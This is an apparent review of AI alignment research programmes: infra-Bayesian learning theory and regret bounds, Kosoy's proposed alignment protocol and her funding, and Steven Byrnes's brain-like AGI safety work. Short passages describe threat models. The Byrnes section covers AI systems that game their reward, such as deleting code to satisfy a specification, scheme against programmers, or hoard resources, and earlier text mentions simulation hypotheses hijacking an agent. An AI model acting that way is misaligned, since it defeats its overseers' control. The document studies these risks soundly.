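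The Bayesian values add up to $100, but the infra-Bayesian values add up to only $70 because each ticket has a different worst case. The infra-Bayesian agent values the two tickets together at $100, since one of them must pay.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on red as highly as a bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less when the proportions are unknown. A single probability of red for each urn can't explain this, but a range around one half for the unknown urn can.

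The coin's chance of heads may change on every toss, or another agent may choose it after watching the previous tosses. The hypothesis remains true as long as the chance stays between 0.4 and 0.7, so the agent doesn't need to model whatever sets the chance. But it still needs some true hypothesis, so the guarantee no longer holds if the chance falls to 0.2.

Kosoy's traffic-light example shows how this might help with a more practical problem. A neighbourhood's residents make a fairly steady total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights themselves. A controller could learn the average total and prepare for the worst split, without predicting how people choose.

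The drawback is that the agent can be too cautious. It declines a heads ticket offered for $45, and if the coin's real chance of heads is 0.6, it gives up an average profit of $15 each time.

### Updating without changing plans

A set of distributions is enough to choose a bet, but an agent also needs to update its beliefs as it learns. Applying the usual Bayesian rule to each distribution separately can make the agent abandon a good plan.

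Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Ticket X pays $100 on red or yellow, and ticket Y pays $100 on black or yellow. Before the draw, the agent prefers Y because it certainly has 60 winning balls out of 90, while X may have only 30. A ball is then drawn, and the agent learns only that it isn't yellow. If the agent just removes yellow from every distribution, it wants to swap Y for X because there may be no black balls. But both tickets would have paid the same on yellow, so learning that the ball isn't yellow gives the agent no reason to abandon its original plan.

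Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule that prevents this. They represent a hypothesis as a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is a fixed offset. Each pair gives a payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent takes the lowest value in the set. When it observes an event L, it changes each pair as follows:

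(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the total reward in each history. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part adds the expected reward from the ruled-out histories to the offset. The agent then rescales the results, which doesn't change its preferences.

In the urn example, suppose k of the balls are black. Ticket Y is worth 100k/90 dollars from the black balls, plus an offset of 100(60 − k)/90 dollars for the yellow balls that the agent now knows were not drawn. The total is always about $67. Ticket X may still be worth only $33, so the agent keeps Y. If every hypothesis is a single probability distribution, this rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

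### Measuring the cost of caution

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for very small problems. In one test, the agent chose between two arms whose probabilities of paying off could change at every step, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second arm because its worst case was better.

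The infra-Bayesian agent did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would choose the same arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also didn't learn from experience in this test. It would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards, since an opponent might be trying to lure it away.

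Another test measured how many points the agent loses by being this cautious. One arm gave one point 70% of the time and the other did so 30% of the time, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also take away 1,000 points. When 99% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent whose prior correctly put the share of risky worlds at 99%. A Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at only 1% had a median regret of about 610.

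When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this percentage. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore helped greatly when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong about the danger, but led to much higher regret when danger was rare and the Bayesian agent knew it.

Infra-Bayesian agents can also handle environments that respond to their policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, open box alone. Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the open box and offered $10 in the closed one. Their agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

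### Regret bounds for cautious learners

An agent can become less cautious by learning which of several possible ranges are true, but not if it knows only one wide range. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions, each with a fixed but initially unknown set of possible outcome distributions. If the sets depend on the action and the unknown hypothesis in a suitable linear way, her algorithm's regret grows roughly as √N over N rounds, apart from logarithmic factors.

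This kind of regret is weaker than usual because Kosoy compares the learner with an agent that knows the true sets and prepares for the worst, rather than with the best action in hindsight. The learner can therefore have low regret and still earn much less than someone who knew what would actually happen.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this to a much larger class of problems. Their hypothesis M gives a set of distributions for each action, and nature may choose any member of that set on each round, even in response to everything the agent has done so far. If f^M(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a, then regret over T rounds is

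Regret = max over θ of ( T · max_a f^M(a) − expected total reward in θ )

where θ ranges over all the ways nature can behave without violating M. Their main upper bound is

Regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much reward the learner may lose because it can't yet distinguish some hypotheses from its current estimate. The other terms come from the learner's prediction method. β bounds the total error of the predictions, α bounds how much they overestimate rewards, and δ is the chance that either bound fails.

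Appel and Kosoy also provide a prediction method that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis bets against the current odds when they conflict with it, and the odds adjust so that the total wealth stays the same. The odds can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because it would eventually win more than all the money in the market. A pessimistic bettor similarly prevents the market from overestimating rewards for long.

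When there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, β is at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, this bound is only about 19. The bound on α grows as √T.

A problem is learnable here if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough prediction method exists, the problem is learnable. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem. The upper and lower bounds are not tight, so they may give very different learning speeds.

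Appel and Kosoy applied their bound to linear problems like those in Kosoy's earlier thesis, and replaced a factor of Z² with Z, where Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space. They also studied robust MDPs, in which nature chooses the next state's probabilities from a set. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they proved a regret bound of about √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires finitely many states and actions, and rewards that satisfy a condition that bounds their total.

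The best previous bound for robust MDPs grew as T^(2/3), while the new one grows as √T. After a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000 respectively. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve similar regret.

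These bounds partly answer the worry about caution. Suppose a learner considers both the range from 0.4 to 0.7 and the narrower range from 0.55 to 0.65, and the coin's chance of heads always stays in the narrower one. Both hypotheses are true, and low regret on the narrower one means bets on heads must eventually do about as well as they would with a 0.55 chance. The learner can therefore benefit from a friendly environment if one of its hypotheses describes the friendliness.

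Traps, which are choices that permanently remove an agent's best options, remain a problem. Appel and Kosoy's setting rules them out because the same hypothesis applies afresh on every round or episode. Their theorems address nonrealizability under that assumption, but they don't show how an agent could learn safely in a world with traps.

### Ambiguous predictions

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studied a simpler kind of uncertainty without probabilities. A learner sees an instance and predicts a set of possible labels. For example, a program that compresses code may need to predict which characters can come next. In Python, a line that begins with "2=" must continue with another equals sign, but many characters can follow "2==".

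The true hypothesis h* gives the labels that are possible for each instance. If the learner predicts the set α and then sees the label y, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The learner is overconfident if α leaves out the label that appears, and underconfident if α includes a label that h* rules out. Underconfidence is hard to correct, because the learner may see one of the labels it predicted and never find out that another was impossible.

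Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and both are possible everywhere except at one unknown position, where only 1 is possible. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can predict both labels at each position until it has seen 1 there 100 times without a 0. It then predicts only 1, and goes back to predicting both if a 0 appears. At the special position, it makes at most 100 mistakes before it switches. Each mistake at another position comes after at least 100 rounds there, so there are at most 100 of those too. The total is at most 200, or 2√N for N rounds.

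Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best worst-case number of mistakes in every problem of this kind either stays below a fixed limit, grows as √N or equals N. In ordinary online learning, where each instance has only one correct label, only the fixed limit and growth in proportion to N can occur. She also defined the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, which gives the exact minimum number of mistakes that a non-random learner can guarantee.

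The results assume that the set of labels is finite and that one of the hypotheses the learner considers is true. Kosoy tried to remove the second assumption, but the usual methods did not seem to work. The paper therefore allows hypotheses to leave some details unspecified but does not cover the case in which they are all wrong. She described the paper as a preliminary step towards the frugal language she needs for realistic agents.

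### Values, physics and other agents

AIXI's goals depend only on its own observations, and better learning would not change that. A person, however, may want fewer people to suffer from malaria even if they never see the difference themselves. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology. An agent could average its goals over all the worlds that fit its observations, but success on that average doesn't guarantee success in the actual world. Two agents with different senses would also have no shared way to compare their goals.

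AIXI also gives itself a privileged place in its model of the universe. It looks for the simplest program that produces its own observations, whereas a physicist looks for simple laws about particles or fields. A formula for the colours at each point on a person's retina would be very complicated, even if the underlying physics were simple.

An AIXI-like agent might therefore decide that somebody is running a simulation just to control what it sees, and that its actions should please the simulators. Paul Christiano raised the possibility that such a hypothesis could take over an AI system's behaviour.

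Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's attempt to remove this privilege. The agent forms hypotheses about the whole universe and the computations it runs. The agent is one of those computations, and its values can refer to any of them. But the original framework imposed a strange restriction on values, called the monotonicity principle. An agent could not count the running of a computation as bad in itself, so it could not directly want to prevent a computation that involved suffering. Kosoy called this by far the framework's biggest problem and later outlined a possible solution.

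An AI system that is supposed to help people also has to recognise them as agents and work out what they want. This is difficult because any behaviour is perfect for some goal. A rock, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a rock. Kosoy proposes a measure that gives a high score only if the behaviour achieves a goal well and the goal is much simpler than a full description of the behaviour. She showed that the measure has a few sensible properties. She also conjectured that two goals that lead to the same ideal behaviour must be essentially equivalent. The conjecture was false as she stated it, though other versions may still be true.

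### Physicalist Superimitation

Physicalist Superimitation, formerly called PreDCA, is a proposed alignment protocol that combines these ideas. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals more effectively than that agent can. For example, an AI system superimitating a chess player would try to win rather than copy the player's mistakes.

For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI system would look for the agents in it, identify the user and infer what the user values. It would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one. It would then choose the policy that best serves the user's values on average across the remaining hypotheses.

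To explain how the system could identify its user, Kosoy imagines it starting up in a room with one person. The person can read everything on its screen, and it can watch them through a camera. This creates a short causal loop that the system has with nobody else. The system would infer the person's values only from the time before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want.

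Kosoy has not proved any of the steps, and describes the protocol as informal.

| Step | What Kosoy has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model the universe and its computations | A mathematical framework and a possible solution to the monotonicity problem | A full account of the solution and a practical way to compute with the framework |
| Find the agents | A tentative measure of agency | A version that works with physicalism and real people |
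| Identify the user | An informal argument from cause and effect | A precise definition and a proof that it picks the right person |
| Infer the user's values | Conjectures, including one that was false as stated | A proof for agents that are less than ideal |
| Pursue the values better than the user can | An informal model of an AI system with faster computers | A formal theory of this advantage |
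| Choose the actions | A description of what to optimise | An algorithm that could do it |
| Keep the system's beliefs acceptable to the user | The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture | A precise statement and a proof |

The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which Kosoy later connected with natural abstraction, is about agents' beliefs converging. It covers only infra-Bayesian physicalist agents that start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. Convergence matters because an AI system with the right values could still cause a disaster if it came to believe something the user would never have accepted.

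Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. If both reason like AIXI, Alice has more reason than Bob to suspect that she is in a simulation, since simulators would gain more by influencing her. If both are physicalist agents and Alice often sees Bob, a convincing simulation of her life must also include him, so Bob has about as much reason as Alice to suspect that he is in a simulation.

Kosoy considers the objection that the simulators might include only a crude copy of Bob, good enough to fool Alice but not one Bob would regard as himself. She replies that the copy would have to be very good to fool an AI system, and that the method for finding agents could be made to recognise crude copies. A more basic difficulty is that the conjecture applies only to physicalist agents, and Kosoy doesn't know whether people are. People's starting assumptions may also differ from the system's. More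 evidence could correct that in a world without traps, but in the real world it might come too late.

Others object that people don't have consistent goals. Kosoy answers that anyone who asks whether an AI system is good or safe is already treating people as having values. She compares the idea of human values with the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Her answer is a good reason to begin with a simple model of human values, but it doesn't show that her measure would find the right values.

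Kosoy's case for her programme doesn't depend on this protocol. She expects the theory to help researchers analyse other proposals, including debate, and she ranks most work on the protocol below the basic problems. After those, she would move from an unrealistic mathematical model to one people could build in at least "some utopian scenario", such as a world where they stopped making AI more capable and had 100 years to get the first system running.

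## How the learning-theoretic agenda has been funded, reported and checked

Each instalment of Kosoy's funding covers much less than 100 years. She first described the whole agenda in a 2018 essay. She has since said that she would probably have written it much later, or not at all, without a prize to compete for. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem.

Kosoy's public record therefore consists mostly of mathematics. Wentworth publishes a review of his year every December, but Kosoy did not publish an updated account of her whole programme until April 2023. She wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people were by then confused about why the mathematics mattered, and that she kept having to explain it in private conversations.

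### From a personal grant to a two-person laboratory

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Kosoy $100,000 in November 2020. Oliver Habryka relied on other people's opinions of the agenda and had strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing and wanted Kosoy to have the money, though not all considered it the most promising direction in alignment. Habryka also knew some of her other work and admired her critiques of other researchers. He was more excited about her grant than any other in that round.

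MIRI itself has also funded Kosoy. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduced her as an independent researcher with support from MIRI and the LTFF. Some of her referees therefore worked for an organisation that has funded her. They may still have been right, and few other people could have judged the work, but the referees' support is weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

The second LTFF grant was also for $100,000, but it covered two years. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023) lists it in a single line, from which donors could not learn what the first grant had led to. At $50,000 a year, the grant was modest by the fund's standards. In the same period, the managers gave David Udell $100,000 and Alexander Turner $220,000, each for one year of alignment research. Kosoy may have asked for less because she had other income.

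Some of the later money went through organisations, including the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit where Kosoy led a project called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". The project was part of a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA said it wanted its theorists to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for describing the world, stating safety requirements and checking proofs that a system meets them.

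ARIA asked for a particular product, which the LTFF never did. But 22 projects were supposed to contribute to the same document, so an outsider can't easily tell whether Kosoy's project contributed what it was supposed to. By August 2026 ARIA listed her project and six others as closed, and the other 15 as active. A closed project could have finished as planned, or ARIA could have stopped it early.

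Kosoy now works with Alexander Appel as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $140,000 for CORAL, with $47,000 from the main track, $71,000 from the freedom track and $22,000 from the simulated average Recommender. ALTER received a separate recommendation of $82,000 for its general work. Wentworth and Lorell, who also work as a pair, received larger recommendations in the same round, of $258,000 and $230,000 respectively.

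MIRI also had influence in this round, since the six Recommenders on the main track included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both senior figures there. But most of CORAL's money came from elsewhere in the process, so its support in 2025 was somewhat broader than MIRI's alone.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year. She reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, MIRI, the LTFF, SFF and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. MIRI and the LTFF paid Kosoy directly instead of funding the group.

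By March 2026 the proposal had raised $0 and Manifund had marked it "Not funded". Nobody had left a comment, so Kosoy received no public questions or criticism from donors. They may have rejected the proposal or never read it, so the lack of funding is weak evidence of what they think of the research.

CORAL's future funding looks uncertain. The LTFF has closed, ARIA lists its project as closed, and CORAL can't count on a second donor lottery win. At the group's reported rate of spending, the whole SFF recommendation would last about four months.

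### What changed between 2018 and 2023

In the 2018 essay, Kosoy mainly wanted to develop a general theory of reinforcement learning, ways for an AI system to learn human values, protection against harmful agents that might form inside the system, and a theory of self-improvement.

All four remained in the agenda in some form in 2023, but she had rearranged them. The first had expanded into most of her list of problems. Value learning had become part of Physicalist Superimitation. She now expected a theory of how to recognise agents to help explain how agents can form by accident. Self-improvement had become one feature of "metacognitive" agents, which run programs internally and learn from the results.

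Infra-Bayesianism was the biggest addition. Kosoy and Appel introduced it in 2020 and extended it to physicalism the following year. It attracted so much attention that people often mistook it for the whole agenda, which Kosoy gave as another reason for writing the new account. She said the agenda's overall spirit had stayed similar and that she still mostly agreed with the philosophy in the original essay.

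None of the main problems had a complete solution by 2023, and none has one now.

| Problem in 2023 | What Kosoy had by then | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning with limited computing power | Several candidate languages for hypotheses, one of which allows fast planning | Still open, and one of CORAL's main subjects |
| Learning when no precise hypothesis is true | An updating rule and an unpublished analysis of regret in a simple setting | Regret bounds published in 2024 and extended in 2025 |
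| Traps | Several proposals | Still open, and part of CORAL's work on metacognitive agents |
| Agents that must learn about each other | Reasons to think infra-Bayesianism could help | Still open, and one of CORAL's main subjects |
| Values and beliefs that don't depend on the agent's own viewpoint | Infra-Bayesian physicalism, with a strange restriction on values | An outline of a way to remove the restriction |
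| Recognising agents and their goals | A tentative measure and some conjectures | No proof that the measure works for real people |

The clearest progress is on learning without a precise true hypothesis. Kosoy announced *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* in 2023 and published it the next year. The first item on her list of further work was to extend its results to full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the world. Appel and Kosoy did part of this in 2025 with their regret bound for robust Markov decision processes. Kosoy also wanted to know how much computing power this kind of learning needs. The 2025 paper gives no efficient algorithm, so much of that question remains open.

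These tasks are close to self-set milestones, because an informed reader can tell whether someone has proved the theorems. But Kosoy attached no dates or probabilities to them, so nobody can say whether the 2025 result was early or late. The result was partial progress by Kosoy and Appel on a task from her list.

In 2023 Kosoy gave low priority to the theory of deep learning, the method behind today's large AI models. Her reasons were that many academics already worked on it and that a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable before anyone knew how to align them. She suggested that alignment researchers should enter the area only if they were prepared to withhold dangerous results.

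CORAL's first subject is now "compositional learning theory", which concerns how a learner can exploit the world being made of parts. Kosoy hopes that it will explain why deep learning works, or lead to rival algorithms with strong guarantees. The work follows from her earlier search for an efficient language for hypotheses. An algorithm that could compete with deep learning would be a major advance in capability, and she had acknowledged in 2023 that other parts of her agenda might carry the same danger. A funder would want to know when she would publish such an algorithm and when she would keep it private.

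### Kosoy's verdict on her own progress

In 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. She thought progress had been "pretty good" for the hours people had put in, though most of the work was still ahead, and she had met no obstacle that made her doubt the whole agenda.

This forecast is more guarded than Wentworth's original plan and much harder to get wrong. Kosoy didn't publish the number of hours, so readers can't calculate the rate of progress. She also didn't say what obstacle would be serious enough to change her mind. She already knew that traps and long passwords make some attractive guarantees impossible, but she treated both as faults in the usual way of defining a guarantee. That is reasonable, though a less sympathetic reader might have counted them against the programme.

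Kosoy's most checkable intention was to scale up "in the coming years" by bringing in more researchers, which she hoped would speed up progress by a significant factor. Appel was already working with her when she said this, and the two were still CORAL's only members when she posted the Manifund request. Others have collaborated with them or studied under Kosoy, but the core group has not grown as she hoped.

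Kosoy set modest goals in the request. She wanted to find a suitable researcher, train them and produce new papers with them. She wrote that this could fail if she didn't find anyone, if the person wasn't skilled enough, or if the chosen direction didn't work out. These are sensible risks to name, but she didn't identify a theorem whose proof would count as success.

### A $50,000 prize with one entry

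Kosoy had already tried to attract outsiders to her agenda. In September 2022 ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to it, with a deadline just over a year away. Entrants could choose from eight topics, including traps, infra-Bayesian logic and how agents behave in large populations. An entry needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties.

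Kosoy would pick three finalists, and four judges would score each from 0 to 4. A winner needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points. The rules excluded anyone who worked for ALTER or had its support, as well as the judges' partners and close relatives. ALTER promised no mentoring because Kosoy wanted to find people who could work with little guidance. She held the competition mainly to hire such people.

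Exactly one submission arrived, and it wasn't good enough to win.

The prize could have provided an outside check if several mathematicians had looked for new results and reported where the theory worked or failed. It drew only one entry, which was unsuccessful, so it mostly shows how few people were willing and able to try. The standard was also very high. Kosoy's four examples of earlier results that would have qualified all came from her own work and Appel's. A newcomer would have had to learn the theory and then match some of its founders' best results, with no guarantee of being paid.

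Wentworth and Lorell offered only $500 for their first problem, but it was a single precise question that a reader could understand in an afternoon. The problem led Alfred and Jeremy to study Wentworth and Lorell's later proof and find the mistake in it. The comparison with ALTER's competition isn't entirely fair, because ALTER wanted to recruit independent theorists, while Wentworth and Lorell wanted an answer. But a funder who wants somebody to test a theory may get more from a small, well-defined problem than from a large prize for a major contribution.

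### What a referee can certify

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* was Kosoy's master's thesis, so it had readers at a university as well as on alignment forums. Her recent papers also belong to an established field with its own conferences. This gives her an advantage over Wentworth, whose mathematics doesn't clearly belong to any academic field.

A referee reviewing the result for robust Markov decision processes, for example, can check the proof and the comparison with earlier bounds, and judge whether the technique is likely to interest other learning theorists. But a referee with several long papers to read may not have the 20 hours that Alfred and Jeremy spent on a single proof.

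Judging whether the theorem helps with alignment requires checking whether real AI systems will meet its conditions, such as operating in a world without traps. A referee who believes that none ever will could still be right to recommend the paper, because the theorem covers only systems that do.

Kosoy thinks that checking the assumptions behind a safety proof might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. A learning-theory conference has no reason to choose referees who know these subjects. It could also reject a paper because its mathematics is too easy, even if the paper matters a great deal for alignment.

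Funders can ask questions that conference reviewers leave out. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of a programme for alignment research. Its staff assessed every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the ability of the team. They helped the 101 shortlisted applicants explain how their work would lead to safer AI, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects were selected, including some in learning theory. Reviewers in such a scheme judge a plan before the theorems exist, so a theoretical programme also needs its results checked later, usually by different people.

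Kosoy also asked other alignment researchers to comment on her 2023 account before publishing it. John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski were among those who found errors and suggested improvements. They know the field well and have no stake in proving her right, but comments on a draft are less useful to outsiders than a published review, because Kosoy decided which suggestions to accept and readers can see only the result.

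### Who has used the theory

The small agents that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 are the clearest test of the agenda from outside CORAL, but they don't cover its harder parts, such as physicalism or learning in a world with traps.

Other people have borrowed the vocabulary without making clear what they meant. An explanation of the thinking behind ARIA's programme mentioned an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". A commenter who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year didn't know what this meant, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. The commenter came to doubt the rest of the plan because the one part they knew something about seemed to be nonsense. Another reader suggested that the phrase might mean testing the safety system inside a video game.

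This minor episode shows why a funder shouldn't treat mentions of a theory as evidence of its influence. Aryal and colleagues' small agents are better evidence, because other people can run similar tests and see where the method does badly.

### Would more researchers help?

Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme doesn't help much. If he is right, funding a third member of CORAL would add little progress. Kosoy replied that her agenda is the opposite, because it has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel.

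Kosoy's list of at least 18 numbered research directions partly supports her, because some contain problems that a mathematician could attack without ever speaking to her. For example, if every second digit of an endless sequence is 0 and the digits in between follow no rule that a computer could calculate, no program can generate the whole sequence. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a predictor similar to AIXI's will still learn to expect the zeros. They left open what happens when the regular part is itself random, for example when every second digit has a 90% chance of being 0. An answer would help Kosoy understand how agents cope with a world they can't fully model, but a mathematician could look for one without agreeing with her about alignment.

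Other directions are less separate. Kosoy offered three possible starting points for an efficient language of hypotheses, and thought the right answer might combine several. She also warned that if researchers succeed in directions that now seem unrelated, someone will have to merge the results into a unified theory. That work would probably fall to the few people who understand the whole agenda. Adding researchers could therefore speed up the production of theorems more than it speeds up progress toward the final theory.

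New people also take a long time to become useful. In *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin offered a six-week course, at four hours a week, for people with the mathematical ability of a university mathematics student. It covered only the first part of the path from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group and funder, paid Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 for a three-month project to summarise infra-Bayesianism. If a capable person needs three months to write a summary, a six-month grant leaves little time for new results.

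Kosoy has worked to shorten this path. She taught a group of researchers in the winter 2024 round of MATS and published recordings of her lectures. The recordings don't cover metacognitive agents or infra-Bayesian physicalism, so anyone who wants to work on those subjects has to start from older, more technical material. The organisers of the course that ALTER was involved in said it attracted "a very promising number" of applications, which suggests that many people are willing to start.

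Far fewer people seem to do original work on the agenda. The lectures are the most visible product of Kosoy's teaching so far. Some of her students may be doing good work elsewhere, but none had become CORAL's third researcher when she asked for money to hire one. ALTER's prize received only one entry, which also suggests that few people do original work on the agenda.

Kosoy's claim about the problems may still be true, because a programme can have plenty of work to share out and still lack people who can do it. But a funder who pays for another researcher also pays for a long period of training, much of it from Kosoy herself, before anyone finds out whether that person can prove something new. The Manifund request allowed about a year for the hiring, the training and the first papers together, which looks optimistic given how long other people have needed just to learn the theory.

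## Yearly reports from Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski

Steven Byrnes reports on his work almost every December, as Wentworth does in his Plan posts. Vanessa Kosoy has published two accounts of her whole programme, five years apart. Abram Demski posted a proposal on Manifund with a budget and a list of planned outputs. Byrnes and Demski both named specific items, so readers can check what became of each.

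### How Byrnes divides the brain

Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes from a large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that someone will eventually work out how it operates or invent something similar. He calls an AI system built this way "brain-like AGI", and he is preparing for it before anyone has built one.

In *My AGI safety research*, posted at the end of 2024, Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random settings and learns during a person's life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific reactions set by the genes. It makes pain bad, and makes eating good when a person is hungry.

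Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the reward function in reinforcement learning, which is the code that calculates the score an AI system learns to increase. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate rewards. If programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting.

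The MuZero example shows only that algorithms of that type need a reward function. It applies to people only if the brain runs a similar algorithm, which is part of what Byrnes is trying to establish. The rodent evidence is more direct, but parenting in mice is very different from a sense of justice.

Social instincts are harder to explain than hunger because the concepts in the Learning Subsystem have no labels. Suppose Jun tells someone that Xiu thinks they are cute. The listener's cortex represents this as a learned pattern of activity, which the genes can't specify in advance. If Jun had said the same about Fang, the pattern would involve much the same parts of the brain, but the listener might feel quite differently. Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem solves this problem by reacting to brief moments when one person simulates another's feelings. By the end of 2024 he had a rough account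 of how this could produce compassion, spite and the drive to feel liked or admired.

### Why he wants a different reward function

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function for it. Byrnes expects them to begin with obvious ones, such as a reward for making money. If the system cheated, they would switch it off, change the code and try again. He thinks this would work while the system was weak and fail catastrophically once it was capable enough to scheme against them.

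Cheating is hard to rule out because engineers want the system to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of. A system told to remove all memory leaks from a file could delete the code. This meets the specification as well as a clever repair would, and Byrnes sees no principled way to distinguish the two.

An agent that cares about the world months from now also has a reason to gather resources and keep its options open, because both can help it later. If its reward function gives it no reason to care about people, it may treat them as obstacles. An AI system without long-term goals would be safer, but Byrnes thinks it would achieve very little and a less careful company would soon overtake its makers. He therefore wants a reward function that leads to a capable agent that has long-term goals but isn't ruthless. He doesn't think ruthlessness is inevitable, because people have long-term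 goals too and at least a few turn out wise and kind.

Byrnes has two rough plans. The first is to give the AI system a desire directly, such as wanting to follow the law. The system will keep learning, though, and its idea of the law may change into something its makers never intended. The second is to build something like human social instincts into the reward function, but those instincts may have good effects only in agents that think at human speed and live among others of similar power. Byrnes wrote at the end of 2025 that both plans had severe, perhaps unsolvable, problems and that he had no better ideas.

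All this matters much less if AGI develops from today's large language models. Byrnes accepts that these models often follow instructions sensibly, which he attributes to their learning mainly by imitating people. He thinks this way of learning also limits what they can work out for themselves, and he guesses that they will stop improving before they reach AGI. In each of his last two reviews, he admitted that they hadn't stopped yet and joked that it would happen "any day now". He gave no date, so continued progress makes the guess less plausible but can't refute it. He also argues, independently of this guess, that nobody knows what form AGI will take and that far fewer safety researchers are preparing for the brain-like kind.

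### Who has paid Byrnes

Byrnes started as a hobby blogger in 2019. He credits Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery with helping him get started on grants in 2021 and 2022. The Astera Institute and its founder, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, have funded him since August 2022. Byrnes thanked them in both reviews but did not say how much they paid.

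Byrnes's funding is unusually steady for a solo agenda. He has had the same main backers for more than three years, while applicants to SFF face new Recommenders every round. But outsiders have no equivalent of the Long-Term Future Fund's write-ups on Wentworth and Kosoy, so they depend heavily on his own reports.

### The plans for 2025

Byrnes published his next review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), on 11 December. He had skipped a year before the 2024 review, but this time he did not, so readers could compare reports from two consecutive years.

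| Planned for 2025 | Reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Work out what a reward function for brain-like AGI should look like | Several posts and a glossary, but no design he would recommend |
| Consider training environments and ways to test the system | Still part of the plan for 2026 |
| Consider what developers should do with AGI | Posts on how suddenly AGI might arrive and why alignment is hard; he abandoned another on a world with several competing AGIs |
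| Return to social instincts later | Three posts, though his wider break from neuroscience continued |
| Keep up with the rest of AI safety | A book review, and long exchanges with researchers who disagree with him |
| Teaching and outreach | Two podcasts, a revised talk, two conferences, a workshop and a 200-page edition of his introductory series |
| "Probably" a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal in the spring | Not mentioned |

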